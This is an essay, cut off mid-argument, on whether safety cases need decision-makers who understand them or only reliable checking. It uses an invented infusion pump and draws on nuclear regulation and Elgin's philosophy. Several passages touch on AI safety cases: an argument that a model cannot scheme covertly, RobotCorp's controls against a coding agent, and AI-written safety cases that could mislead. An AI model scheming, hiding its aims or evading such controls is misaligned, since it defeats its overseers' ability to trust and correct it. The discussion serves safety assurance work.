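# Does safety assurance require human understanding, or only justified confidence?

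## What assurance is, and the two positions

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, researchers and some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been working out how to write safety cases for those systems.

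A safety case is meant to provide assurance, which means good grounds for believing that a system will work as it should and will not cause harm. Some hold that having such grounds requires whoever approves the system to understand the case for it. Others hold that a checking process with a known record is enough, even if nobody follows the reasoning.

The older alternative to a safety case is a list of requirements. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and a developer supplies evidence for each. Rushby (2017) points out in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that those objectives came from committee meetings and earlier editions, with little rationale for why meeting them should make software safe. A safety case has to include that rationale.

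### Who writes, reviews and relies on a safety case

The organisation that builds or runs a system writes the system's safety case or pays someone else to write it. In the British nuclear industry, that organisation, the "dutyholder", keeps the legal responsibility either way. ONR's *Safety cases* (2026), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, adds that owning a safety case requires understanding the case, its assumptions and the operating limits derived from it, and having enough technical skill to act on contractors' work.

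A reviewer, someone other than the author, then examines the case without rebuilding it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe the assessor's task as making sure that the developers have done theirs, with the option of commissioning separate analyses. Finally, a decision-maker approves or refuses use of the system and answers for the result. The decision-maker may be a person or a body, such as a regulator, a company board or a hospital.

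After approval, operators and maintenance crews also rely on the safety case, sometimes without knowing that it exists. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, killing 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that operators at RAF Kinloss had never heard of the aircraft's original safety case, and that only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. Feakins and colleagues call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has been trying to move away from such cases. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance and a return to safety cases as practical tools for running a site.

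### Claims, argument and evidence in one example

An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as drugs, into a patient at a controlled rate. In its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case for each new pump, in the hope of reducing recalls and injuries.

The manufacturer of an invented pump claims that it is acceptably safe for giving prescribed drugs to adults on a hospital ward when trained nurses operate it. The safety case lists twelve hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. The FDA counts the tubing, the power cord, the user and the surroundings as parts of the system. The hazards below are of types found in the FDA's guidance, but the controls and evidence are invented.

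| Hazard | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air in the line | Bubble sensor stops the pump | Bench trials with injected bubbles |
| Blocked line | Pressure sensor stops the pump and sounds an alarm | 300 bench trials with clamped tubing |
| Leaking connection | Locking connectors | Pull and pressure tests |
| Pumping mechanism out of calibration | Self-check at start-up | Flow measurements over 1,000 hours |
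| Too many extra doses on request | Lock-out timer | Software tests |
| Wrong dose typed in | Limits for each drug and a confirmation screen | Trials with 40 nurses |
| Flat battery | Early warning | Discharge tests |
| Overheating | Thermal cut-out | Tests in a heated chamber |
| Radio interference | Shielding | Laboratory immunity tests |
| Silent alarm | Second speaker | Tests with one speaker disabled |
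| Software crash during an infusion | Separate circuit halts the pump | Tests with deliberate crashes |
| Contaminated fluid path | Sterile single-use tubing | Sterilisation records |

A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as that the pump detects a blocked line. Evidence is the factual material relevant to the claim, including test data, measurements, analyses or expert opinion. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. It is the easiest part to overlook, and a table like this one has no column for it.

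Rushby separates two kinds of step in an argument. In an evidential step, the reader judges whether observations are strong enough to support a claim. An example is whether 300 trials with clamped tubing, all ending in an alarm, establish that the pump detects blockages. In a reasoning step, the reader judges whether several smaller claims together imply a larger one. For example, if the pump detects a blockage, stops at once and sounds an alarm that a nurse will hear, then the blocked line is under control. A last reasoning step leads from the twelve claims of control to the claim that the pump is acceptably safe. Rushby wants every finished reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. A step that only makes its conclusion likely has a gap, and the argument's author ought to find out what belongs in it.

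A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety argument. Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, since each is a way for things to go wrong. The blocked-line row is open to several defeaters. A ward report of a blockage with no alarm would contradict the claim. If the trials had used an earlier version of the software, the evidence would lose its force. And on a noisy ward, the alarm might sound without any nurse hearing it, so the conclusion would not follow even if every test result was correct. Philosophers call these rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters, though Rushby does not find the names very helpful. He insists that several reviewers with different points of view look for defeaters, because authors tend to look for whatever confirms what they already believe. The author can respond by changing the case or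 by showing that the doubt is mistaken, and Rushby would keep the whole exchange on file for the next reviewer.

### Justified confidence

None of this produces certainty, and testing alone is far from enough for very dependable systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of another *n* hours without a failure is about 50%. Civil aircraft need a critical failure rate of around one in a billion per hour, and showing that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. The rest of the assurance has to come from prior confidence that the design contains few or no faults.

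Rushby shows where that confidence enters the calculation. A system with no faults cannot fail, so only the faulty possibility contributes:

P(failure on one demand) = P(failure, if faulty) × (1 − P(no faults))

Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that a protection system was faulty, and asked for tests showing fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. If they had put the probability of no faults at 0.9, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have supported the same one-in-1,000 figure. Rushby warns that this simplifies the mathematics. The 0.9 is a degree of belief, which somebody has to form by working through the case or by trusting a person or process that has done so.

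Justified confidence is belief that a system is safe, held as strongly as the available grounds support. Confidence can be too low as well as too high, and a hospital that turns down a good pump may go on using a worse one. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that people have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that none remains that could change the decision. They describe the essence of justified confidence as "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They are writing mainly from the developers' viewpoint, so although this seems to equate justified confidence with understanding, the developers may understand a system thoroughly while the person who approves it does not.

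### Safe, sound, and fit to rely on

Three questions about the pump are easy to confuse: whether it is safe, whether the argument for its safety is sound, and whether a particular person is entitled to rely on that argument.

Safety is a property of the pump, while soundness is a property of the argument that the pump is safe. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A sound argument for safety therefore guarantees a safe pump, but a pump can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound. Rushby illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Similarly, a manufacturer might test the wrong version of the software and still happen to ship a safe pump.

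Two people with the same safety case can differ in whether they are entitled to rely on it. A clinical engineer who has spent three weeks studying the pump's safety case may be entitled to rely on it, while a purchasing manager who glanced at the summary is not. A person can also be entitled to rely on an argument and still be wrong. If a laboratory forged the sterilisation records skilfully enough, the engineer would have had good grounds for relying on the safety case even though the pump was dangerous.

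Suppose the purchasing manager has not followed the argument but knows that a process with an excellent record has accepted it. The dispute is about whether this entitles the manager to rely on the argument.

### The two positions

The understanding requirement is the position that a safety case gives assurance only if the decision-maker understands it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, takes it from a principle of British nuclear regulation and extends it to critical systems generally. On this view, decision-makers must understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and be accountable for it afterwards. Understanding a safety case roughly means grasping it well enough to explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, though the word "understanding" has several meanings that need to be separated.

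The strongest form of the requirement, set out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), allows a decision-maker to defer to others on parts of a case rather than reconstruct every calculation. The decision-maker must still understand what each such part contributes, give defensible grounds for trusting the people who produced it, and record what remains unclear and whether the decision depends on it. The position appeals to people because someone who will answer for a patient's death should be able to give a better reason for approving the pump than that it passed.

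The reliable-checking view holds that a safety case gives assurance if a process known to be reliable has accepted it, regardless of who understands it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out an exacting version of this view, modelled on a branch of computer science in which a verifier with limited powers questions a much more powerful prover. In this version, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing any error that exists, whatever answers the prover gives. Suppose a single spot check would expose a serious flaw in the pump's case one time in five. Twenty independent checks would then all miss the flaw only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the twentieth power), and whoever ran them would not need to know how a pump works. The paper leaves each application to supply the one-in-five figure or its equivalent, which may be the hard part for a safety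 case.

A strong version also has to specify what the process is reliable about. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes an author's claim from the artefact that a tool runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. A validated tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but that verdict doesn't show whether the artefact matches the claim. So the process has to be reliable at every step from the pump on the ward to the verdict "accept".

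The reliable-checking view appeals to people because societies already depend on procedures of this kind, often with good results. Rushby reported that, as of 2017, nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, even though nobody had a good account of why the DO-178C guidelines worked. Some incidents did involve flawed requirements, which fall under different guidelines, but the programmers may have implemented those requirements correctly.

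### Where they part

The two positions agree about the pump as described. A competent engineer can follow the whole case, and by reading it, the engineer both carries out a reasonably good check and comes to understand it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) makes the same observation about mathematics and science. As long as somebody had to read a result to confirm it, the reader came to understand it too. An exact machine checker can confirm the same result without anyone understanding it.

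The two positions disagree when no competent person can follow the whole assurance case. One cause is length, which was a problem before AI wrote any of these cases. Rushby wrote in 2017 that assurance cases are generally too large for anyone to comprehend in full, and recommended checking them one step or one claim at a time. A team that works this way can have good grounds for accepting every step even though no member understands the entire argument.

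*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) concludes that when an AI system's proof is too long for people to inspect, they have to trust the system that wrote it, even if the proof is machine-checked. That goes too far, because a proof checker such as Lean is a separate program that rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But people still have to trust the checker and trust that the formal statement means what they think it means.

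Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case was historically sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system. Pressure to decide quickly and the use of AI to generate documents have weakened that inference. Researchers are increasingly using language models to generate assurance cases, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that these could be difficult to tell from human work. ONR now expects a dutyholder to be open about any use of AI in drafting the text, compiling the arguments or doing the analysis.

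The disagreement is sharpest when the system under review is an AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing safety research to AI agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, however, predicts that avoiding deference to AI systems will become infeasible for more and more decisions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) plans for a time when people cannot easily judge an AI system's actions, and proposes having a second, equally capable system point out the flaws.

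Suppose the pump's manufacturer has a language model write a 4,000-page safety case overnight, and a second program accepts it by morning. The hospital has no assurance yet under the understanding requirement, because nobody there could explain why the pump is safe. Under the reliable-checking view, the hospital should find out how often the second program has accepted bad safety cases for similar pumps, and it can buy the pump if that rate is low enough.

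## What it means to understand a safety argument

Whether a decision-maker must understand a safety case depends partly on what understanding is. A nurse who can set up an infusion pump, the engineer who designed its pressure sensor and a manager who has read the summary of its safety case could each truthfully say they understand the pump. Bloomfield, Barrett and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argued in *True Enough* (2017) that the study of knowledge should pay more attention to understanding and less to truth.

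### A grasp that a person can use

Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, separates understanding a single statement from understanding a whole subject, and her account is mainly about the second. Roughly, a person understands a subject if they hold a connected body of commitments about it, those commitments answer to the facts, and the person can use them.

Catherine Elgin writes of commitments rather than beliefs because people often reason from things they do not think are literally true. She judges commitments together because they support one another. In a review of *True Enough*, Henk de Regt (2018) mentions her example of a student's stolen Latin book. None of the witnesses is reliable alone, but their statements fit together well enough to support one account of the theft.

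A well-made conspiracy theory fits together too, so Elgin also requires a connection to the facts. A sample can provide one. As Bloomfield explains, a swatch of cloth in a catalogue has a certain colour and also stands for it. Test results can work the same way if they have the feature in question. Clamping the pump's tube raises the pressure in the line, as a blockage on the ward would, so the trials are evidence about blockages but not about leaks.

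The last condition is being able to use what one grasps, which means manipulating it for one's own ends. As Elgin (2022) writes in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, "Grasping is not looking." The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on understanding (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

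Knowing that a conclusion is true takes much less than understanding the argument for it. The entry describes a person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. The person now knows the cause but would probably still ask how the moon does it. Similarly, an engineer might tell a purchasing manager that the pump is safe with a blocked line because a pressure sensor shuts the pump off. The manager now knows the reason but could not say whether the sensor would also detect a half-blocked line.

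A single sentence gave the manager that knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on so easily. Myles Burnyeat thought it could not, because a teacher can explain a disease well to students who still fail to understand it. Stephen Grimm replies that someone who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to pass on an understanding of why they are late. That works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. An engineer who has assessed ten similar pumps might likewise learn from a short briefing what a newcomer would need weeks to work out.

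Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red involves being able to notice if it changes. If she is right, understanding a safety case may just mean knowing a lot about it, including what would follow if parts of it changed. Someone who knows only the case's conclusion would lack understanding on either view.

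### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Elgin's most distinctive claim is that understanding can rest on statements that are false. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The model behind it treats molecules as spheres and leaves out the attraction between them. Real molecules are not spheres, and they do attract one another, but at low pressure neither fact makes a noticeable difference. Physicists also have a more accurate formula, the virial equation:

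pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The virial equation can be as precise as anyone likes, because each further term takes more account of the forces between molecules. Elgin argues that scientists still have a good reason to keep the simpler ideal gas law. Where that law works, its success shows that attraction between molecules is negligible, which a reader could easily miss in a long string of corrections. She calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods".

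A simplification that helps with one question can mislead on another. Suppose the pump's safety case treats every blockage as a clamp that shuts the tube completely, and all 300 trials ran at 100 millilitres an hour. Pressure behind a blockage builds only as fast as the pump pushes fluid in, so an alarm that sounded after one minute in the trials would take about 100 minutes at one millilitre an hour. The trial results are a good enough guide for a bag of saline, but not for a slow infusion of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure. Understanding the argument includes knowing at which flow rates those results can be relied on.

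De Regt complains that Elgin leaves the role of truth ambiguous. Elgin says understanding must answer to the facts, but also that a representation, true or false, is acceptable if it belongs to an account in "reflective equilibrium", meaning that its commitments support one another and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Frigg and Nguyen think she gives up truth too quickly because she reads models literally. In their view, users can learn something true from a model once they know how to interpret it. This disagreement changes little for a safety case, since somebody still has to work out which uses of the pump the clamp trials cover. But a manufacturer could abuse the phrase "true enough" to excuse a convenient assumption, so each simplification needs its own justification.

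Elgin also rejects reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. She would accept a commitment only if responsible members of a community of inquirers would endorse it on reflection. Anyone who agrees with her is close to rejecting the reliable-checking view. But her account of understanding doesn't depend on rejecting reliabilism, so someone could accept that account and still think a safety case can give assurance without anyone understanding the case.

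### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

Experiments published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil cast doubt on the easiest way to find out whether decision-makers understand a safety case, which is to ask them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

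Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in children and in expert adults.

People may overestimate their understanding of a device partly because they confuse operating it with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can refer to either. A nurse who sets up a pump every day might sincerely claim to understand it without knowing what makes its alarm sound. People may also feel that they know whatever they could easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests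 that search engines and AI systems will strengthen this illusion, particularly when a source gives a shallow explanation that seems deep.

Bloomfield applies the illusion of depth of understanding to reviewers, who may mistake familiarity or fluent text for a real grasp of the safety case. This extrapolates from findings about devices such as zips and can openers, but it is plausible because a safety case is largely about mechanisms. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion may also affect scientists' thinking.

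The fall in ratings is hard to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People who lower their ratings may therefore be losing confidence generally rather than discovering a particular gap. A manager who becomes less confident after trying to explain the pump may still not know which part of the safety case they have misunderstood.

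A question with a right answer is more informative. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists preregister their studies, which means recording their hypotheses and plans before they see the results. Several of Barrett and colleagues' tests for decision-makers work on the same principle.

### Two documents and four things to understand

Bloomfield proposes two documents that would make understanding visible to other people. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It builds on the safety case by checking whether the parts fit together, the evidence is sound, and each simplification is true enough. It also compares the case with outside sources and explains any surprising differences. A case can look coherent if its authors leave out awkward facts, so Barrett and colleagues add prompts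 for spotting this, such as whether anyone has glossed over an expert's dissent.

The Personal Understanding Statement comes from the person who will decide. Its main claim is that this person understands enough to make this decision, and Barrett and colleagues divide the claim among four objects of understanding:

- **The safety justification** consists of the claims, the argument and the evidence. For the pump, the decision-maker should know how the trials and controls for the twelve hazards support the claim that it is safe. One test is to ask which evidence the approval could least afford to lose.
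- **The system in its setting** includes the tubing, the nurses and the noise of the ward as well as the pump. A decision-maker could describe how a blocked line would harm a patient, from the first rise in pressure onwards, with the safety case closed.
- **The decision** covers what the hospital wants the pumps for and what would follow from a mistake. The decision-maker could estimate the cost of waiting six months, including any harm from the old pumps.
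- **The choice of frame** is the reason for asking this question and not another. The decision-maker could explain why the hospital is considering new pumps when it could repair the alarms on the old ones.

Barrett and colleagues treat choosing the right frame as a requirement that must be met first. A hospital board might understand everything about a new infusion pump and still have answered the wrong question if most of the hospital's infusion accidents came from staff shortages.

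### Five abilities, with a test for each

For each object, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The tests below adapt those of Barrett and colleagues to the pump.

| Ability | Sample test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, trace the steps from the 300 trials to the claim that a blocked line is under control | The steps match the case, or the decision-maker can defend the difference |
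| Explain | Tell a colleague from another department, without notes, why the pump is safe, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can restate the argument, and no answer amounts to "the case says so" |
| Predict | An engineer reveals a change, such as use at one millilitre an hour; write down which claims weaken | The written prediction agrees with the engineer's analysis, or the reasoning behind it is good |
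| Challenge | Look for errors that an expert has planted, without knowing how many there are | The decision-maker finds and explains every one; well-argued false alarms do no harm |
| Revise | Suppose the pressure sensor's test results are unreliable; say what the hospital should now do | The decision-maker names the claims that lose support and the smallest change that would restore them |

Nobody will pass every test on every part of a long case, so the statement also lists the gaps and whether each one matters to the decision. A decision-maker who doesn't know how the sterilisation process kills bacteria might need only the result. Not knowing how long the alarm takes at low flow rates is more serious, and the decision-maker has to close that gap before approval or justify deferring to someone else. Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record any unease they cannot yet explain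 and investigate it as a possible defeater.

### The two trials

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the exercise, playing both the experts and the decision-makers.

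They began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was not good enough at scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, to cause severe harm inside Google. The team examined four simplifications in the case, such as treating an AI system's stealth as equivalent to a human's, and found that none was true enough. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the argument that relied on the fourth. The team eventually added controls and changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying to develop those controls.

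Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method drove the engineering. It may have, but no second team worked on the same problem without the method, so nobody knows how many of these doubts an ordinary review would have raised.

The personal statements were less complete. Each of the four people covered only one object, although a real decision-maker would have to cover them all. The statement about the decision lacked its main claim, and the team had not yet developed a test of revising the safety justification. Writing the statements still made people admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped build. One wrote that they did not understand at all how the team had derived its target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The case in fact contained no derivation. Another remarked that a good argument "can produce the feeling of understanding faster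 than the understanding actually arrives", and was wary of this one because it looked so complete.

The second trial used the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The team sketched an Understanding Basis for a decision by heads of government to sign a treaty against building superintelligence, but ran out of time to write a Personal Understanding Statement.

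No decision-maker has taken any of the tests from either trial, so nobody knows how many competent people would fail them or whether those who pass make better decisions. The marking also needs work. An expert who plants an error knows whether the decision-maker found it, but the RobotCorp team left several other tests to self-assessment or agreement among the project group. A group that shares a misunderstanding would probably conclude that it had passed.

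### Hard cases

A health official might be able to recite the pump's safety argument, hazard by hazard, but not say what would change it. Suppose a children's ward asks to use the pump. The official remembers that the safety case covers only adults, but has no idea which of the twelve controls might fail for a child. On Elgin's account, the official has the right information but can't use it, and so doesn't understand the argument. The test of explaining includes questions because a recital could easily hide this inability.

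An engineer who designed the pump but never read its safety case has nearly the opposite problem. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. For example, people normally use a map of Manhattan as a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out. Similarly, a safety case is a vehicle for understanding the pump. The engineer understands the pump without the safety case, and might predict its behaviour better than anyone who relied on the document. But the engineer does not know the basis for the pump's approval. If a supplier changed the tubing, the engineer could say how the pump would behave, but not whether the trials in the safety case still applied.

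A decision-maker can also fully understand an argument that is wrong. Suppose the pump's safety case assumes that nurses always hear the alarm, but on a noisy ward they do not. A decision-maker who has mastered the case understands the argument but not the pump in its setting. Some of the RobotCorp tests would miss this, because passing them means agreeing with the case's own logic. A better test has the decision-maker predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, such as how many nurses will respond to an alarm within a minute. In one of the RobotCorp tests, the decision-maker does this by writing down a prediction before each attempt to defeat the controls. Since Elgin allows harmless falsehoods, a decision-maker who relies on a wrong argument can still understand the system if the error does not affect the decision.

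The last case is a team that understands jointly what no member understands alone. An engineer knows that the alarm is slow at low flow rates, a pharmacist knows which drugs run that slowly, and a ward sister knows how often nurses check each patient. None of them alone can tell whether the pump is safe for those drugs. If they pool their knowledge, they can work it out, and it seems fair to say that the team understands. But nobody will notice the danger if they each sign off their own part and never talk. One could test the team by asking it for a single prediction about the effects of a change that involves every member's specialism.

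Barrett and colleagues expect that for the most critical systems, understanding will be spread across people and artefacts. This makes the understanding requirement easier to meet when the decision-maker is a board whose members confer, but harder when a single chief executive has to answer for the decision and relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain. Counting artefacts as part of the understanding also brings the two positions closer, because if a team's joint understanding can include its software tools, some of its confidence will come from checks that no member can follow.

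## Arguments that the decision-maker must understand

If a team and its tools can share the understanding of a safety case, it is less obvious why the person who approves the system needs to understand any of it. Engineers who argue that safety assurance requires human understanding base their arguments on doubts, responsibility, change and effort. They rarely state the premises of these arguments, but stating them makes it easier to see whose understanding each argument requires.

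### Doubts that could change the decision

Indefeasible confidence, which no remaining doubt could overturn, does not require people to remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that some always remain, but people must know about them, have examined them and have consciously decided what to do about them. Confidence falls short if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or if people know about a doubt and have not dealt with it. The argument runs:

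1. A safety case gives assurance only if it justifies confidence that the system is safe.
2. It justifies confidence only if no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.
3. Establishing that no such doubt remains takes near-complete understanding of the system, its hazards and its controls.
4. The decision-maker is the one who has to establish it.
5. So a safety case gives assurance only if the decision-maker has near-complete understanding.

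The third premise is plausible because doubts are often invisible in the evidence itself. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight that evidence *e* gives to a claim *c*, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight = [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] / [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

Suppose the claim is that the infusion pump detects every complete blockage at 100 millilitres an hour, and the alternative is that it misses one in 100. A pump that detects every blockage would pass all 300 clamp trials. A pump that misses one in 100 would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the trials have a weight of about 0.9. Now suppose the claim is that the alarm sounds within five minutes at one millilitre an hour. Every trial ran at 100 millilitres an hour, so a pump that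 is slow at low flow rates would have passed just as easily, and the same 300 trials have a weight of zero for this claim.

The results don't reveal this, so a reader has to know that pressure builds more slowly at low flow rates. Somebody still has to make these judgements, though Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on them and think "low", "medium" and "high" will usually do.

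It is much less clear that this person must be the decision-maker. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "we" must know about the remaining doubts, but don't specify who "we" are. They give most of the work to the developers. They also value competent outside reviewers as a defence against the developers' bias, but note that these reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

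People can also pass their confidence on to others as a number. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if people have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults, and it completes *n* hours of testing without a failure, it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without a critical failure. A hospital board could use the 95% figure without being able to derive it.

Even the people who write the case do not examine every doubt directly. To conclude that the pump is safe because twelve hazards are controlled, they must also claim that the list includes every hazard and that they have considered the hazards in combination as well as singly. Bloomfield and Rushby would let them support this claim with evidence that someone diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby treat formal proofs similarly. A tool carries out the proof outside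 the safety case, and the result enters the case as evidence, along with reasons for trusting the tool. Near-complete understanding, as they use the phrase, therefore includes some trust in reliable processes.

A defender of the argument can reply that the standard refers to a decision, and that nobody can tell whether a doubt would change a decision without knowing what the decision involves. The manufacturer's engineers can discover that the alarm takes 100 minutes to sound when the pump delivers one millilitre an hour. Whether that delay matters depends on which drugs the hospital gives that slowly, how often nurses check the patients and how well the old pumps perform. If the doubt remains, someone must decide whether to accept it, and the engineers have no authority to make that decision for the hospital.

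This reply preserves part of the argument. Somebody must understand nearly everything about the pump, and the decision-maker must understand the remaining doubts, which might fit on a page in a good safety case.

### Answering for a risk

The argument from responsibility is aimed more directly at the decision-maker:

1. Whoever approves a system must be able to answer for the harm it does.
2. A person can answer for a risk only if they grasp it.
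3. A safety case gives assurance only if it puts the decision-maker in a position to answer for the approval.
4. So a safety case gives assurance only if the decision-maker grasps the risk.

Bloomfield bases his version on FP.4, a principle of British nuclear regulation. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), FP.4 requires dutyholders to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" of a site through a "comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". Bloomfield applies this to the people who make the decision, and adds that they must be accountable for the decision.

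He says that he is generalising, and his version differs from FP.4 in ways that matter. FP.4 applies to the dutyholder, which is normally a company, and not to the individual who signs or to ONR, which has to be satisfied with the safety case. It concerns hazards, which ONR defines as anything capable of causing harm, whereas a risk is the chance that somebody will suffer that harm. It also does not mention accountability. That comes from FP.1, under which the company that holds the site licence has the prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. Combining the two principles is reasonable, but neither requires any particular person to understand the safety case.

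ONR also judges understanding largely from documents. According to its *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), a guide for inspectors, a dutyholder shows that it understands its hazards by including suitable analyses in the safety case. For a complex or very hazardous plant, these cover the faults that the design must withstand, the probabilities of accidents, and severe accidents. Appearing to meet the numerical risk targets is not enough on its own. Relying on documents worked well when only people who understood a plant could write such analyses. It works less well now if Barrett and colleagues are right that a good document has become weaker evidence of its writers' understanding.

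ONR is revising the principles. Its draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the words "effective understanding" but replaces the comprehensive and systematic process with a "suitable and sufficient safety assessment". Under the draft, directors and senior managers are accountable for safety and should rely on the safety case for accurate information. People can rely on a document without understanding it, but the draft also says that safety cases should be understandable to everyone who uses them. The public consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version.

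One objection is that people constantly answer for decisions that depend on expertise they lack. A health minister answers to parliament for a vaccination programme without being able to check the trial statistics. A judge sends someone to prison on DNA evidence without knowing how to analyse a sample. If they can properly answer for those decisions, a hospital's chief executive can answer for a pump without having the expertise to assess its safety.

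But ministers and judges usually understand a good deal about what they are deciding. The judge knows what the DNA evidence is supposed to prove, hears lawyers for the other side question the expert, and can explain why the evidence was convincing. In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), ONR similarly expects a nuclear company that buys in work to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that it can recognise when it needs work done, specify the work, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result. Some of the people with these skills can be contractors who work as part of the organisation. ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents, including the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010.

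An intelligent customer can take responsibility for work it could not have done itself, provided it is able to judge that work. So the example of ministers and judges shows only that decision-makers can do without technical expertise. They may still need to understand the work well enough to judge it.

A supporter of the reliable-checking view could say that a chief executive can answer for the pump by pointing to the record of the process that accepted it. "Answering for" a decision can mean taking the consequences, which requires no understanding, or giving adequate reasons. The argument that the decision-maker must understand needs the second meaning, but the process's good record is a reason for accepting the pump.

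British safety law suggests why justified confidence may not be enough. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949), a court ruled that this means weighing the risk against the time, trouble and money needed to avert it. An employer may leave a risk in place only if that sacrifice would be greatly disproportionate to the risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that the employer has to prove this on the balance of probability.

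Suppose a change costing £20 a pump would make the alarm faster at low flow rates. A verdict that the pump is acceptably safe does not show that anyone compared this cost with the harm the change could prevent. A checker might make that comparison, but the hospital would have to explain why it adopted the checker's view of how much a patient's safety is worth. To explain that, the chief executive needs to understand the risk and the alternatives, but not how the pressure sensor works or how the engineers analysed its test results.

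### Noticing when a verdict stops applying

Approval happens once, but a hospital may use a pump for ten years. This leads to an argument about change:

1. Systems, their surroundings and what people know about them change after approval.
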